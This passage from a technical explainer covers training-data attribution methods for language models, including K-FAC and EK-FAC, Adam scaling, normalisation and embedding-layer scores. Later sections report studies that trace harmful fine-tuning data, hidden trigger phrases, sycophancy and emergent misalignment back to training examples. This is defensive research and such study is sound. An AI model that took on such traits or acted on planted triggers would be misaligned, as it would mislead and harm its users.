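In the top row the right-hand weight is about 50 times the left-hand one, but in the bottom row it is only about twice as large. If the training example and both queries have the upstream gradient (1, 0.1), the gradient factor without damping is 1 + 0.01/0.01 = 2. The query with activation (10, 1) then scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the query with (10, −1) scores 0. With damping, they score 2.0 and 0.98. The second query's score is no longer 0 because damping gives its activation terms, +1 and −1, different weights, so they don't cancel.

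Damping matters most where the eigenvalues are small. A pair of directions whose eigenvalue Λᵢⱼ is far above the damping term λ keeps a weight of about 1/Λᵢⱼ, while a pair whose eigenvalue is far below λ gets about 1/λ, however small that eigenvalue is.

λ has no standard value. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, sets it to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer. In the example above, this would be about 2.55, which is larger than three of the four eigenvalues. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses 10⁻¹², which changes only extremely small eigenvalues. Two studies can therefore use the same method but weight the same directions very differently.

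Factored damping is a workaround that keeps the product form. Sindlinger and colleagues add a separate constant to each factor, proportional to its mean eigenvalue:

(aᵀ(A + λᾱI)⁻¹a′)(δᵀ(S + λσ̄I)⁻¹δ′),

where ᾱ and σ̄ are the mean eigenvalues of A and S. This isn't the same as adding one constant to the whole block. Multiplying out the denominators gives

(αⱼ + λᾱ)(σᵢ + λσ̄) = αⱼσᵢ + λᾱσᵢ + λσ̄αⱼ + λ²ᾱσ̄,

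and the two middle terms grow with the eigenvalues.

Because each factor has its own matrix, Sindlinger and colleagues can merge the reweighting with the small projection matrices that compress the gradients. This is faster because they never have to form a full-size reweighted gradient. They used this version for their main K-FAC results. In a check on 16 query pairs per grammatical construction, its rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with those from reweighting the full gradient before compressing it.

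### EK-FAC refits the eigenvalues

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but replaces each product σᵢαⱼ with a measured value Λᵢⱼ, the mean square of the pseudo-gradient along that pair of directions. In the one-weight example, K-FAC gave 4, while EK-FAC gives the correct value of 8. The table of Λᵢⱼ values generally doesn't have rank one, so the score is a weighted sum even without damping, and factored damping is not available.

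Refitting also accounts for how strongly the gradients of a text's tokens correlate. A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its mean square depends on this correlation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean square of the sum along some direction is 1,000 times that of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent with mean zero, and 1,000,000 times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammatical roles to be closer to independent and directions related to a text's topic to be closer to identical, so no single multiplier can correct both.

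A and S are computed as if tokens were independent, but Λ is fitted to gradients summed over all the tokens of a text. This makes the gradient's average size correct along every pair of directions, though it does not capture correlations between different pairs, because EK-FAC never changes the eigenvectors.

The extra accuracy requires another pass over the data and more memory. For the 768×3,072 matrix, the eigenvectors and the table Λ contain 12.4 million numbers in total, 5.25 times the number of weights in the matrix. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by also ignoring some of the curvature within each layer.

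### Compressing the reweighted query gradient

Because computing the training gradients is so expensive, a researcher wants to score many queries in one pass over the data, which means keeping all of their reweighted gradients in memory. Grosse and colleagues store each one as a sum of 32 outer products, a rank-32 approximation. For the GPT-2 matrix, that takes about 123,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million. If the outer products are pₖqₖᵀ, a training text's score at that layer is

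Σ_t Σₖ (δ_t·pₖ)(a_t·qₖ),

so the calculation still consists of activation products and gradient products.

Before reweighting, the rank of a query's gradient is at most the number of tokens in the query. Undamped K-FAC would preserve this limit, since it multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side, which cannot raise the rank. Damping and EK-FAC can raise it because they divide each entry by its own number. Nevertheless, on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that scores from rank-32 approximations of the reweighted gradients were almost the same as scores from the full gradients after reweighting.

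Two later studies are less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 between rank-32 scores and scores from randomly projected gradients. The random projections may account for part of the disagreement. The researchers also ranked sentences by the difference between two scores, one for a correct sentence and one for a nearly identical incorrect one, and small errors matter more in a difference. Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and found that storing gradients at lower numerical precision worked much better than a low-rank approximation. They suspect that gradients in these models are not close to low rank.

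### The price of treating layers as independent

Consider a network with two layers of one weight each. The curvature matrix is [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]], where ρ says how strongly the two weights are linked, and both the training gradient and the query gradient are (1, 1). The inverse is

1/(1 − ρ²) · [[1, −ρ], [−ρ, 1]],

so the exact score is (2 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 + ρ). K-FAC drops ρ and gets 2, whatever its value. At ρ = 0.5 the exact score is 1.33, at ρ = 0.9 it is 1.05, and at ρ = −0.5 it is 4.

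The link ρ measures how similarly the two weights change the network's outputs. If ρ is close to 1, raising either weight has nearly the same effect, and the layerwise score counts that effect twice. If ρ is negative, the effects of raising both weights partly cancel, so the weights can move further together without disturbing the outputs on other data.

Ignoring ρ can also hide an influence completely. If the training gradient is (1, 0) and the query gradient is (0, 1), the layerwise score is 0 but the exact score is −ρ/(1 − ρ²), or about −0.67 at ρ = 0.5. The training example directly changes only the first weight, but the second weight then shifts to compensate, which raises the query's loss.

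Grosse and colleagues see the approximation's clean attribution of influence to layers as an advantage. With the full inverse, one can still add up the score layer by layer, but each layer's share then depends on the training gradients of all the other layers. A statement such as "layer 20 contributes 5% of the score" therefore describes the approximate score, and the exact score may divide differently.

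Some theory supports dropping the links between layers. Hong and colleagues cite a result for randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer, in which the entries between layers become negligible relative to those within layers as the number of output classes grows. This may be relevant to language models, which have tens of thousands of output tokens. But language models are also deep and trained, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments the links between layers grew strongly with depth.

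### Adam's scaling

Curvature is not the only thing that reweights gradients. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. At each step it changes a weight by −η mᵢⱼ/(√vᵢⱼ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we leave aside the contribution of earlier gradients to m and treat v as fixed, one step on a training token lowers the query's loss by an amount proportional to

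Σᵢⱼ (δᵢδ′ᵢ)(aⱼa′ⱼ) / cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ = √vᵢⱼ + ε.

This has the same form as the damped score, but i and j now number the matrix's actual rows and columns. It becomes a single product only if the table of 1/cᵢⱼ has rank one, which Adam doesn't ensure. Because v includes the current gradient, the effects of the examples in a batch are also no longer additive.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapt the method that Wang and colleagues designed for plain gradient descent. They hold Adam's averages from the previous step fixed and replace 1/(√v + ε) with a linear approximation around its previous value. Then they multiply out the update and drop every term that contains the current gradient squared or cubed. This leaves a term from earlier gradients, which is the same for every example in the batch, and the example's own gradient with each entry divided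 by the previous step's cᵢⱼ. The linear correction appears only in the dropped terms, so the result is the same as using the previous denominators.

Ding and colleagues then apply the ghost dot-product, but they don't explain how the division fits into it. The version with two grids requires a single product for each pair of tokens. One can instead calculate token by token, dividing the query's gradient G′ by c entry by entry: Σ_t δ_tᵀ(G′/c)a_t. This is exact for the remaining gradient term.

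The method added little computation. GPT-2 small processed 87.9 examples per second with scoring and 92.4 without. Before linearisation, the Adam-aware scores correlated at more than 0.99 with the measured effect of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for scores that assume plain gradient descent. The paper also gives figures of 0.74 and 0.11 for the gradient-descent scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The linearised scores correlated at 0.98 with the exact Adam-aware ones, but only 0.75 during the first ten training steps, when Adam's averages change fastest.

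These correlations are for single updates, not a full training run. Ding and colleagues did retrain a small sentiment classifier after removing the 10% of examples with the lowest Adam-aware scores. It reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% after removing 10% at random.

Researchers can also use Adam's scaling when they compute scores after training. *Bergson* (2026) describes another attribution library, which supports a version of TrackStar that divides gradients by Adam's running averages and then applies an empirical Fisher matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues tested TrackStar without the optimiser's scaling, so their results do not show whether the scaling helps.

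### Does better curvature improve attribution?

Hong and colleagues tested each approximation separately on small, fully connected networks where they could compute the exact Hessian. The networks were trained on 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and measured how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the outcomes. More exact curvature generally gave better predictions. The Hessian did best, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, then the Gauss-Newton matrix without links between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

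For a network of depth 8, the table shows how much each step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total curvature error and to the total loss of attribution accuracy.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Accuracy loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Accuracy loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
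| Using EK-FAC within layers | 30% | −2% (a gain) | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the lost accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), EK-FAC's approximation within layers contributed the largest share of the error, and dropping the links between layers contributed the largest share of the lost accuracy. Across all their settings, dropping these links accounted for 9% to 47% of the lost accuracy. The differences between methods shrank as training approached convergence, so the later shares are of a smaller total.

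The experiment discarded very small eigenvalues instead of using damping, and it included no transformers. Both choices may help explain why results for language models look different. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or more on a GPT-2-type model with damping, and judged the extra pass for EK-FAC unnecessary. Damping makes small eigenvalues matter less, so errors in them may have little effect on the ranking. For diffusion models, however, Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that EK-FAC was notably better than K-FAC.

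The evidence on links between layers is also mixed. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse of the full damped matrix, including these links, through thousands of small steps. LiSSA is itself approximate, so their similar accuracy does not prove that the links are unimportant. Hong and colleagues point to ASTRA, a more recent method that uses EK-FAC to speed up a similar step-by-step calculation. ASTRA gave more accurate attribution than EK-FAC alone on several kinds of network.

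*dattri-LLM* compares methods with a reference based on leaving out training examples. Scores from full EK-FAC had rank correlations of 0.66, 0.43 and 0.40 with the reference in the three test settings, while TrackStar's were lower, at 0.52, 0.33 and 0.37. Compressing the activations and upstream gradients to 64 numbers each before applying EK-FAC gave 0.70, 0.42 and 0.30. Compression therefore did not lower the correlation much in the first two settings, but it did in the third, where it also cut the computing time from 3,444 seconds to 126.

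MAGIC, which follows the whole training run instead of using curvature at the final weights, reached 0.83 in the setting where full EK-FAC reached 0.66. Some of EK-FAC's remaining error therefore probably comes from ignoring the training history, which a better curvature matrix would not fix. MAGIC took 1,265 seconds, compared with 17 for EK-FAC.

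## What the activation and gradient factors each contribute

At one weight matrix, a training token and a query token contribute (a·a′)(δ·δ′) to the influence score. The first inner product, the activation factor, measures how similar the model's representations of the two contexts are at this layer. A training step changes the matrix's output most for inputs that resemble the training activation, so this factor sets how strongly the step affects the query.

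The gradient factor, δ·δ′, measures whether the two examples push the layer's output the same way. A positive value means the training example's correction would also help the query, and a negative value means it would hurt.

The factors multiply, so the score is small whenever either of them is close to zero. For example, a recipe and a court report may both push the model to give the word "the" a higher probability at some point, but if the model represents the two contexts as unrelated, training on one hardly affects the other at that layer. Conversely, two texts that both begin "She opened the" have identical contexts, but they push the model towards different words if one continues with "door" and the other with "letter".

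The activation factor can also be negative. The training step then shifts the query's output in the opposite direction to the training example's. If the gradient factor is negative too, the score is positive, because a correction that would have hurt the query is reversed and helps it. If the layer below ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, every activation entry is zero or positive. The plain activation factor then can't be negative, so the gradient factor alone determines the sign. With K-FAC, the activation factor can be negative even in this case, because the inverse of A usually has negative entries.

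### A worked example at the output layer

At the output layer, the upstream gradient is the prediction error vector r, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on the query. If token 1 is correct, the query's error vector is r′ = (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3).

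Suppose the model predicts the same probabilities for a training example. If token 1 is correct there too, the two errors are identical and

r·r′ = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.98.

If token 2 is correct instead, r = (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and

r·r′ = −0.16 − 0.25 + 0.09 = −0.32.

The table combines these values with an activation factor of 0.9 for a similar context and 0.1 for a different one. In the last row, the model already predicts the training example well, with probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Its error is only (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), so r·r′ = 0.12.

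| Training example | a·a′ | r·r′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar context, token 1 correct | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Similar context, token 2 correct | 0.9 | −0.32 | −0.288 |
| Different context, token 1 correct | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Different context, token 2 correct | 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.032 |
| Similar context, token 1 correct, model already confident | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.108 |

Training on the first example raises the probability of token 1 in a context much like the query's, which helps on the query. Training on the second example hurts because it raises the probability of token 2 at the expense of token 1 in that same context. The harm is smaller than the first example's benefit, partly because the second example also lowers the probability of token 3, which helps on the query.

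The third and fifth examples have almost the same score for different reasons, which only the separate factors show. The third requires a large correction in an unrelated context, and the fifth requires a small correction in a similar one.

### Well-learned examples and outliers

The fifth example teaches the right answer in the right context, yet its score is about an eighth of the first example's. The model has little left to learn from it, so another training step on it would barely change the weights. A text that taught the model a fact early in training can therefore score low once the model predicts that fact confidently. TracIn can still give such a text credit if it uses a checkpoint saved before the model learned the fact.

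High-loss outliers can score highly even when their contexts differ from the query's, because their errors are large. Suppose the model gives a training example the probabilities (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and token 1 is correct. The error is (−0.99, 0.09, 0.90), and its dot product with the query's error is about 1.11. With an activation factor of only 0.2, the score is 0.22, twice that of the well-learned example in the similar context.

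The size of this effect is limited at the output layer because a prediction error vector can't be longer than √2. Activations have no such limit, and neither do upstream gradients in lower layers. A text's gradient also sums contributions from many tokens. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which introduces an attribution method called RepT, notes that gradient length in language models depends strongly on the number of tokens in the text.

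Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, separate the size of the errors from the rest of the score by writing it as

L(x) · S(x, x′) · L(x′).

L is the loss saliency, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, and S is the similarity of the two examples as the model processes them. In a language model, each L is a vector, the prediction error r, and S is a matrix between the two errors. For one weight matrix and one pair of tokens, let K hold the derivatives of the token scores with respect to the matrix's output, so that δ = Kᵀr. The score is then

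(a·a′)(δ·δ′) = rᵀ [(a·a′) K K′ᵀ] r′.

The similarity term in brackets contains the whole activation factor and part of the gradient factor. KK′ᵀ compares how a change in this layer's output affects the token scores of the two examples. Two examples with the same prediction error can therefore have a gradient factor near zero in a lower layer, if the layers above pass changes on differently for each. The output layer has no layers above it, so K is the identity matrix and the similarity is just a·a′.

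The same form covers influence functions, which put the inverse curvature inside S, and representer points, an older method that uses only the last layer. Representer points set the query's saliency to 1 and keep only the training error's entry for the token under study. If that is token 1, the first two examples in the table would score in the ratio 0.72 to −0.18. These scores measure each example's contribution to the model's raw score for token 1 instead of to its loss on the query.

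The query's saliency also affects comparisons between queries. If the model is very confident about a correct completion, r′ is small and every training example tends to get a low score. A query with a lower top score than another therefore doesn't necessarily depend less on particular training texts.

### What normalisation changes

Dividing the inner product of two gradients by their lengths gives their cosine. For a single token at one matrix, the length of the gradient is ‖a‖‖δ‖, so the cosine is also a product of two factors:

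cos(a, a′) · cos(δ, δ′).

If the activations in the worked example all have length 1, the activation factors are already cosines and only the errors need rescaling. The well-learned example's error has a cosine of 0.99 with the query's error, so that example's score rises from 0.108 to 0.89, close to the first example's 0.9. The outlier ranked above the well-learned example before normalisation, but its score falls from 0.22 to 0.17, so it now ranks far below.

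Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, derive this kind of score from a limit on how much the model may change. They look for the training example whose reweighting would change the query's loss most if the weights may move only a fixed distance. An example's pull on the weights is H⁻¹g, where g is its gradient, so the answer is the example with the largest value of

|score| / ‖H⁻¹g‖.

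A second version limits the expected change in the model's predictions instead of its weights. It divides the influence score by √(gᵀH⁻¹g), the square root of the example's influence on itself. If K-FAC is used to approximate H, the self-influence of one token at one weight matrix is (aᵀA⁻¹a)(δᵀS⁻¹δ), so the division rescales the activation and gradient factors separately.

Barshan and colleagues compared ordinary and normalised influence rankings on a small image classifier. They took the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, so each ranking could select up to 50,000 different images. The ordinary ranking selected only 4,869, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. The normalised ranking selected 26,430, with an average probability of 0.928. So the ordinary ranking was returning the same few poorly predicted images for many different test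 images.

The outliers that ordinary influence ranks first do have large effects. In a test on handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example for each of 100 queries and retrained a simple classifier. Removing the example that ordinary influence ranked first changed the weights and losses about ten times as much as removing the one that the normalised score ranked first. The normalised score measures an example's effect on the query relative to its overall effect, so it no longer estimates what adding another copy of the example would do. It suits someone who wants to explain one prediction, while someone looking for mislabelled data may prefer ordinary influence because its list includes the outliers.

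*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise uses the cosine of gradients because, in an earlier comparison, it best met three minimal tests for explanations by example. One test checks that the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised, and the other two check that the top training example has the same class and the same subclass as the query.

Large gradients are not the only reason the same training examples keep appearing. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music-generation models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment for each of 480 generated pieces. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from each segment's average score over all the pieces, which they call global influence. With plain gradient products, the share was between 11% and 40%, depending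 on the model. With cosines, the share was almost the same and did not fall by more than half a percentage point in any model.

The gradients of the generated pieces shared a common direction, and the segments with the highest global influence were those whose gradients pointed along it. These segments did not have unusually large gradients. For plain products, the rank correlation between global influence and gradient length was between −0.06 and 0.15. A cosine can't remove the effect of the shared direction because it normalizes only the gradients' lengths.

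Accounting for curvature reduces the global share because it gives the shared direction less weight. With LoGra, the share fell to between 6% and 13%. With TRAK, which compresses gradients and reweights them by an estimate of curvature, it was between 2% and 4%.

These results are compatible with those of Barshan and colleagues. They used curvature in both of their rankings, which left normalisation to correct mostly for size. In the music models, every segment also had the same duration, which removed one source of variation in gradient length. For texts of very different lengths, both curvature and normalisation may be necessary.

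Global influence also partly reflects a real effect of the training data. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training segments with the highest global influence and fine-tuned again. In all four models, the log-likelihood of the generated pieces fell further than after a random removal, but the extra drop was small, between 0.001 and 0.019 per token.

### Why word order matters

Grosse and colleagues found that the top training texts for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" all contained a phrase like "first President of the United States", followed later by Washington's name. Only the name counted towards the loss for this query.

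Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts for two invented facts: the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. They measured each text's influence on a query that gave the first part of the fact and asked for the rest. Rewording a text made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the answer came last. Removing the answer brought the influence close to zero.

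Reversing the order, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", sharply lowered the influence. Deleting everything except the name from the reversed text did not lower it further, so the remaining influence came from the name itself, not from the connection between the name and the office.

The same happened with translation. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 training texts also had the English first. One of them, after slight editing, had an influence of 0.116. Putting each Mandarin sentence before its English version lowered the influence to 0.030, and keeping only the Mandarin lowered it to 0.020. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order generally reduced influence by a factor of at least ten, compared with about four in this example.

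Their explanation is that the model processes the words it has read from the bottom layer up, but must work out the details of the next word in the top layers. In the query, the lower layers therefore represent "the first President of the United States", and the upper layers represent "George Washington". In a reversed training text, the reverse is true. As long as different layers don't share weights, an update to what the lower layers represent does not directly change the upper layers.

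The two factors predict the same result without any division of labour between layers. At the last word of the prompt, the query's activation represents a context about the president of Astrobia, and its upstream gradient pushes towards "Zorald". A training text in the same order has a position where both match, so the product is large. A reversed text has no such position:

- Where the model is about to predict "Zorald", the push is right, but the text hasn't mentioned Astrobia yet, so the activation factor is small.
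- Where the text is partway through the phrase about Astrobia, the contexts are more alike, but the model is predicting words such as "Republic", so the gradient factor is small.

Because the two partial matches fall at different positions, the score stays low.

This account also explains the influence that remains. An invented name such as "Zorald Pfaff" is probably several tokens, and predicting the later ones from the earlier ones is the same task in both texts. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations within the name do not depend on the phrase after it. Deleting that phrase can affect these positions only through errors backpropagated from later words, and the experiment suggests that this effect is small.

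It also casts doubt on the condition about shared weights. The update δaᵀ moves the output in the direction δ for inputs that resemble a. If a represents the name and δ moves the output towards the office, the update connects the name to the office. Connecting the office to the name would require a different update, in which a represents the office and δ moves the output towards the name. Using the same matrix in every layer would therefore not make the model learn both directions from one text.

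GPT-2 uses the same matrix in its embedding and output layers. This matrix may be an exception, because the cross terms in its score can match a name that the model receives as input in one text with a name that it predicts in the other. Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP matrices, so their experiment could not detect this. Their account and the two-factor account could both be right, and scoring the reversed texts layer by layer would help separate them.

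Grosse and colleagues caution that a model could still learn to use a fact in both directions over a full training run.

### How far activations alone suffice

Computing activations takes only a forward pass, so a ranking that ignores gradients would need much less compute. But in the worked example, the first, second and fifth training examples would all score 0.9 without the gradient factor, although one helps the query, one hurts it and one hardly matters.

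In some tests, this loss of information did not matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and varying numbers of benign ones. For each harmful response from a fine-tuned model, they ranked the training examples by how similar their hidden states were to the response's, and separately by each of three gradient-based scores. For Llama 2, the table compares hidden-state similarity with the best gradient-based score in each column.

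| Harmful : benign | Top example harmful, hidden states | Top example harmful, gradients | Harmful examples found in top 20, hidden states | Harmful examples found in top 20, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 20 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 97.9% | 65.5% |
| 20 : 60 | 97.5% | 52.5% | 49.7% | 33.8% |
| 20 : 230 | 97.7% | 7.3% | 51.3% | 14.3% |

Ranking examples by their hidden states almost always put a harmful one first, but in the more realistic mixtures it found only about half of the harmful examples. With the second model, Mistral, it found 16.1% of them in the last mixture, compared with 10.8% for the best gradient-based score. It did better at matching examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. With five different triggers in the data, the top example had the right trigger in at least 95% of cases, while no gradient-based score exceeded 43%.

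Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions work poorly on language models, partly because changes in the weights do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Their tests don't fully support this conclusion, because an example counts as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query. This criterion favours any method that finds similar texts, whether or not those texts changed the model.

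Gradient length may explain part of the failure. In the last mixture, 8% of the examples were harmful, so a random ranking would put a harmful one first about 8% of the time. Plain gradient products for Llama 2 did so only 0.1% of the time. A few benign examples with large gradients could produce this result by ranking first for nearly every query.

Gradients can also identify harmful training data. RepT, the method from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, uses gradients with respect to the model's internal representations instead of its weights. When 250 harmful examples were mixed with 4,750 clean ones, it found the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision.

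#### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested rankings by retraining models on the selected data. They wanted to trace a general trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, instead of one particular response. They represent the trait by a vector v in one layer's activations and measure how strongly a text x expresses it by f(x) = v·a(x). Concept Influence is an influence function with the gradient of f in place of the gradient of the query's loss. Up to sign, the score is

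∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

To get from this score to one that uses only activations, Kowal and colleagues make four simplifications:

1. They replace the curvature with the identity matrix, which leaves ∇f(q)·∇L(z).
2. By the chain rule, this equals vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ u. Here J holds the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights, and u is the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. They replace J_q J_zᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves v·u.
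3. They replace u with the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the response the model would give by itself. The result is called the projection difference.
4. They leave out the model's own response, which gives v·a(z), the vector filter.

The second step discards the activation factors, since J_q J_zᵀ is the term that combines the two examples' activations in the lower layers. The remaining term, v·u, compares directions at the layer's output, as the gradient factor does. The vector filter therefore stands in for a gradient in this derivation, although it looks like an activation factor. Kowal and colleagues describe these scores as first-order approximations, but the second and third steps are justified only as plausible, and the derivation does not bound their error.

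Like a gradient, the projection difference usefully gives low scores to examples the model has already learned. If the model would already give the training response, the difference is zero and so is the score. The vector filter, by contrast, gives such an example a high score.

In the main experiment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Half of each dataset was benign. Training on narrow data like this can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained model was.

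For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The two activation-based scores beat ordinary influence functions on the opinion and medical advice datasets, whose training texts resembled the conversations used to measure the trait. On the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

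This pattern fits what activations can represent. Both scores are computed from the activations of the training response itself, so dangerous medical advice can score as evil directly. A wrong sum does not, even if training on it changes the model's character. Only a method that estimates the effect of training has a chance of detecting that change.

For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference worked best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what it would have written by itself.

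The savings are large. The table shows the time to score 1,000 training examples. For the two gradient-based methods, this excludes the time to estimate the curvature.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

The methods scored many individual examples differently. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods use gradients and curvature. Concept Influence scores generally agreed more closely with the two activation-based scores, which use the same vector v. How a researcher specifies the behaviour can therefore affect the ranking as much as whether the method uses gradients. The vector probably also explains part of Concept Influence's advantage over ordinary influence functions,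 because a query's loss gradient reflects everything in the text. For one query about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws, influence functions ranked training texts about legal terms and tax relief highly.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2-7B, on a public collection of assistant conversations, some of them toxic. Training on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. This was the best result of any method, so gradients gave no clear advantage on ordinary data with openly toxic passages.

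#### Narrowing the search with word similarity

A compromise is to select candidates with a fast similarity measure and then score only those with an influence function. The rationale is that when the activation factor is small, the product usually is too, so filtering by similarity might discard few influential documents. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, propose this with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that compares words without using a model. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, once by BM25 and once by the size of their EK-FAC influence. EK-FAC took about an hour per query on 16 graphics processors.

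For OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance. With plain gradient products instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was 1%. This fits the evidence that curvature and normalisation stop the same few documents from topping every list.

The overlap is still too small to rely on a short list of candidates chosen by BM25. Only 28% of the 100 most influential documents were among the 1,000 most similar by BM25, so a search limited to those 1,000 would miss the other 72%. The overlap also ranged from nearly complete for some queries to none for others. Word similarity is a poor substitute for activation similarity because a model can represent two texts similarly even when they share few words. Choosing candidates by their hidden states instead might miss fewer influential documents.

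## The embedding layer: shared tokens and cancellation

Looking up a token's vector in the embedding layer is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector e_w, which has a 1 in the entry for token w and 0 everywhere else. The activation at this layer is therefore just the token's identity, and the activation factor for a training token w and a query token w′ is

e_w · e_w′ = 1 if w and w′ are the same token, and 0 otherwise.

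Only pairs of identical tokens contribute to the layer's score, and each pair adds δ·δ′. Grouping the pairs by token gives

Σ_w D_w · D′_w,

where w runs over the tokens that both texts contain. D_w is the sum of the upstream gradients at every position where w occurs in the training text, and D′_w is the same sum for the query. Adding before multiplying is safe here because all the activations in a group are identical.

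Suppose the training text is "the dog chased the cat" and the query is "the cat slept". The training text's upstream gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at its two uses of "the" and (2, −1) at "cat". The query's are (1, −1) at "the" and (1, 1) at "cat". The training gradients at "the" sum to (1, 1), so "the" contributes (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. "Cat" contributes (2, −1)·(1, 1) = 1. Words that appear in only one text contribute nothing, so the score is 1. If the query said "kitten" instead of "cat", the score would be 0, even if the model treats the two words almost alike.

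Yeh and colleagues call this score TracIn-WE, for word embeddings. The embedding layer is large, with 23 million weights in BERT-base, but the score takes little computation because a text has a gradient only for the tokens it contains, and two short texts typically share fewer than five. For longer texts, Yeh and colleagues keep only the ten positions with the largest gradients, which also prevents an unimportant word from getting a high score through repetition.

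They leave out curvature because the full curvature matrix of this layer would be far too large. K-FAC would avoid that problem. For one-hot activations, its matrix A is diagonal and contains the token frequencies, so A⁻¹ changes the activation factor of a shared token from 1 to the inverse of the token's frequency. A word that makes up 5% of the data would get a factor of 20, and one that occurs once in a million tokens would get a factor of a million, unless damping reduced it. Search-engine formulas also give rare words more weight, though less steeply.

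### What the gradient at a word contains

The activation factor depends only on whether two words are the same, so all other information in the score comes from the gradient factor. A word's upstream gradient is computed by passing the prediction error back through all the layers above, so it depends on the label, the surrounding words and how much the word matters to the prediction.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in four invented sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the reference pair, "I think he is very annoying" implies "I do not like him". The table shows the inner product of the gradient at "not" in this pair with the gradient at "not" in each of the others.

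| Compared pair | Relation | Inner product at "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is boring; I do not like to read | Implies | 0.34 |
| Reading is boring; I do not hate burying myself in books | Contradicts | −0.12 |
| She not only started the piano before she could speak…; she started music very long ago | Implies | −0.05 |

In the first comparison, "not" is used the same way and the labels match, so the value is positive. A different label makes the second value negative. In the third, "not only" is not a negation, and the value is close to zero. The gradients at "not" have similar lengths in all four pairs, so the differences in value come mostly from the gradients' directions.

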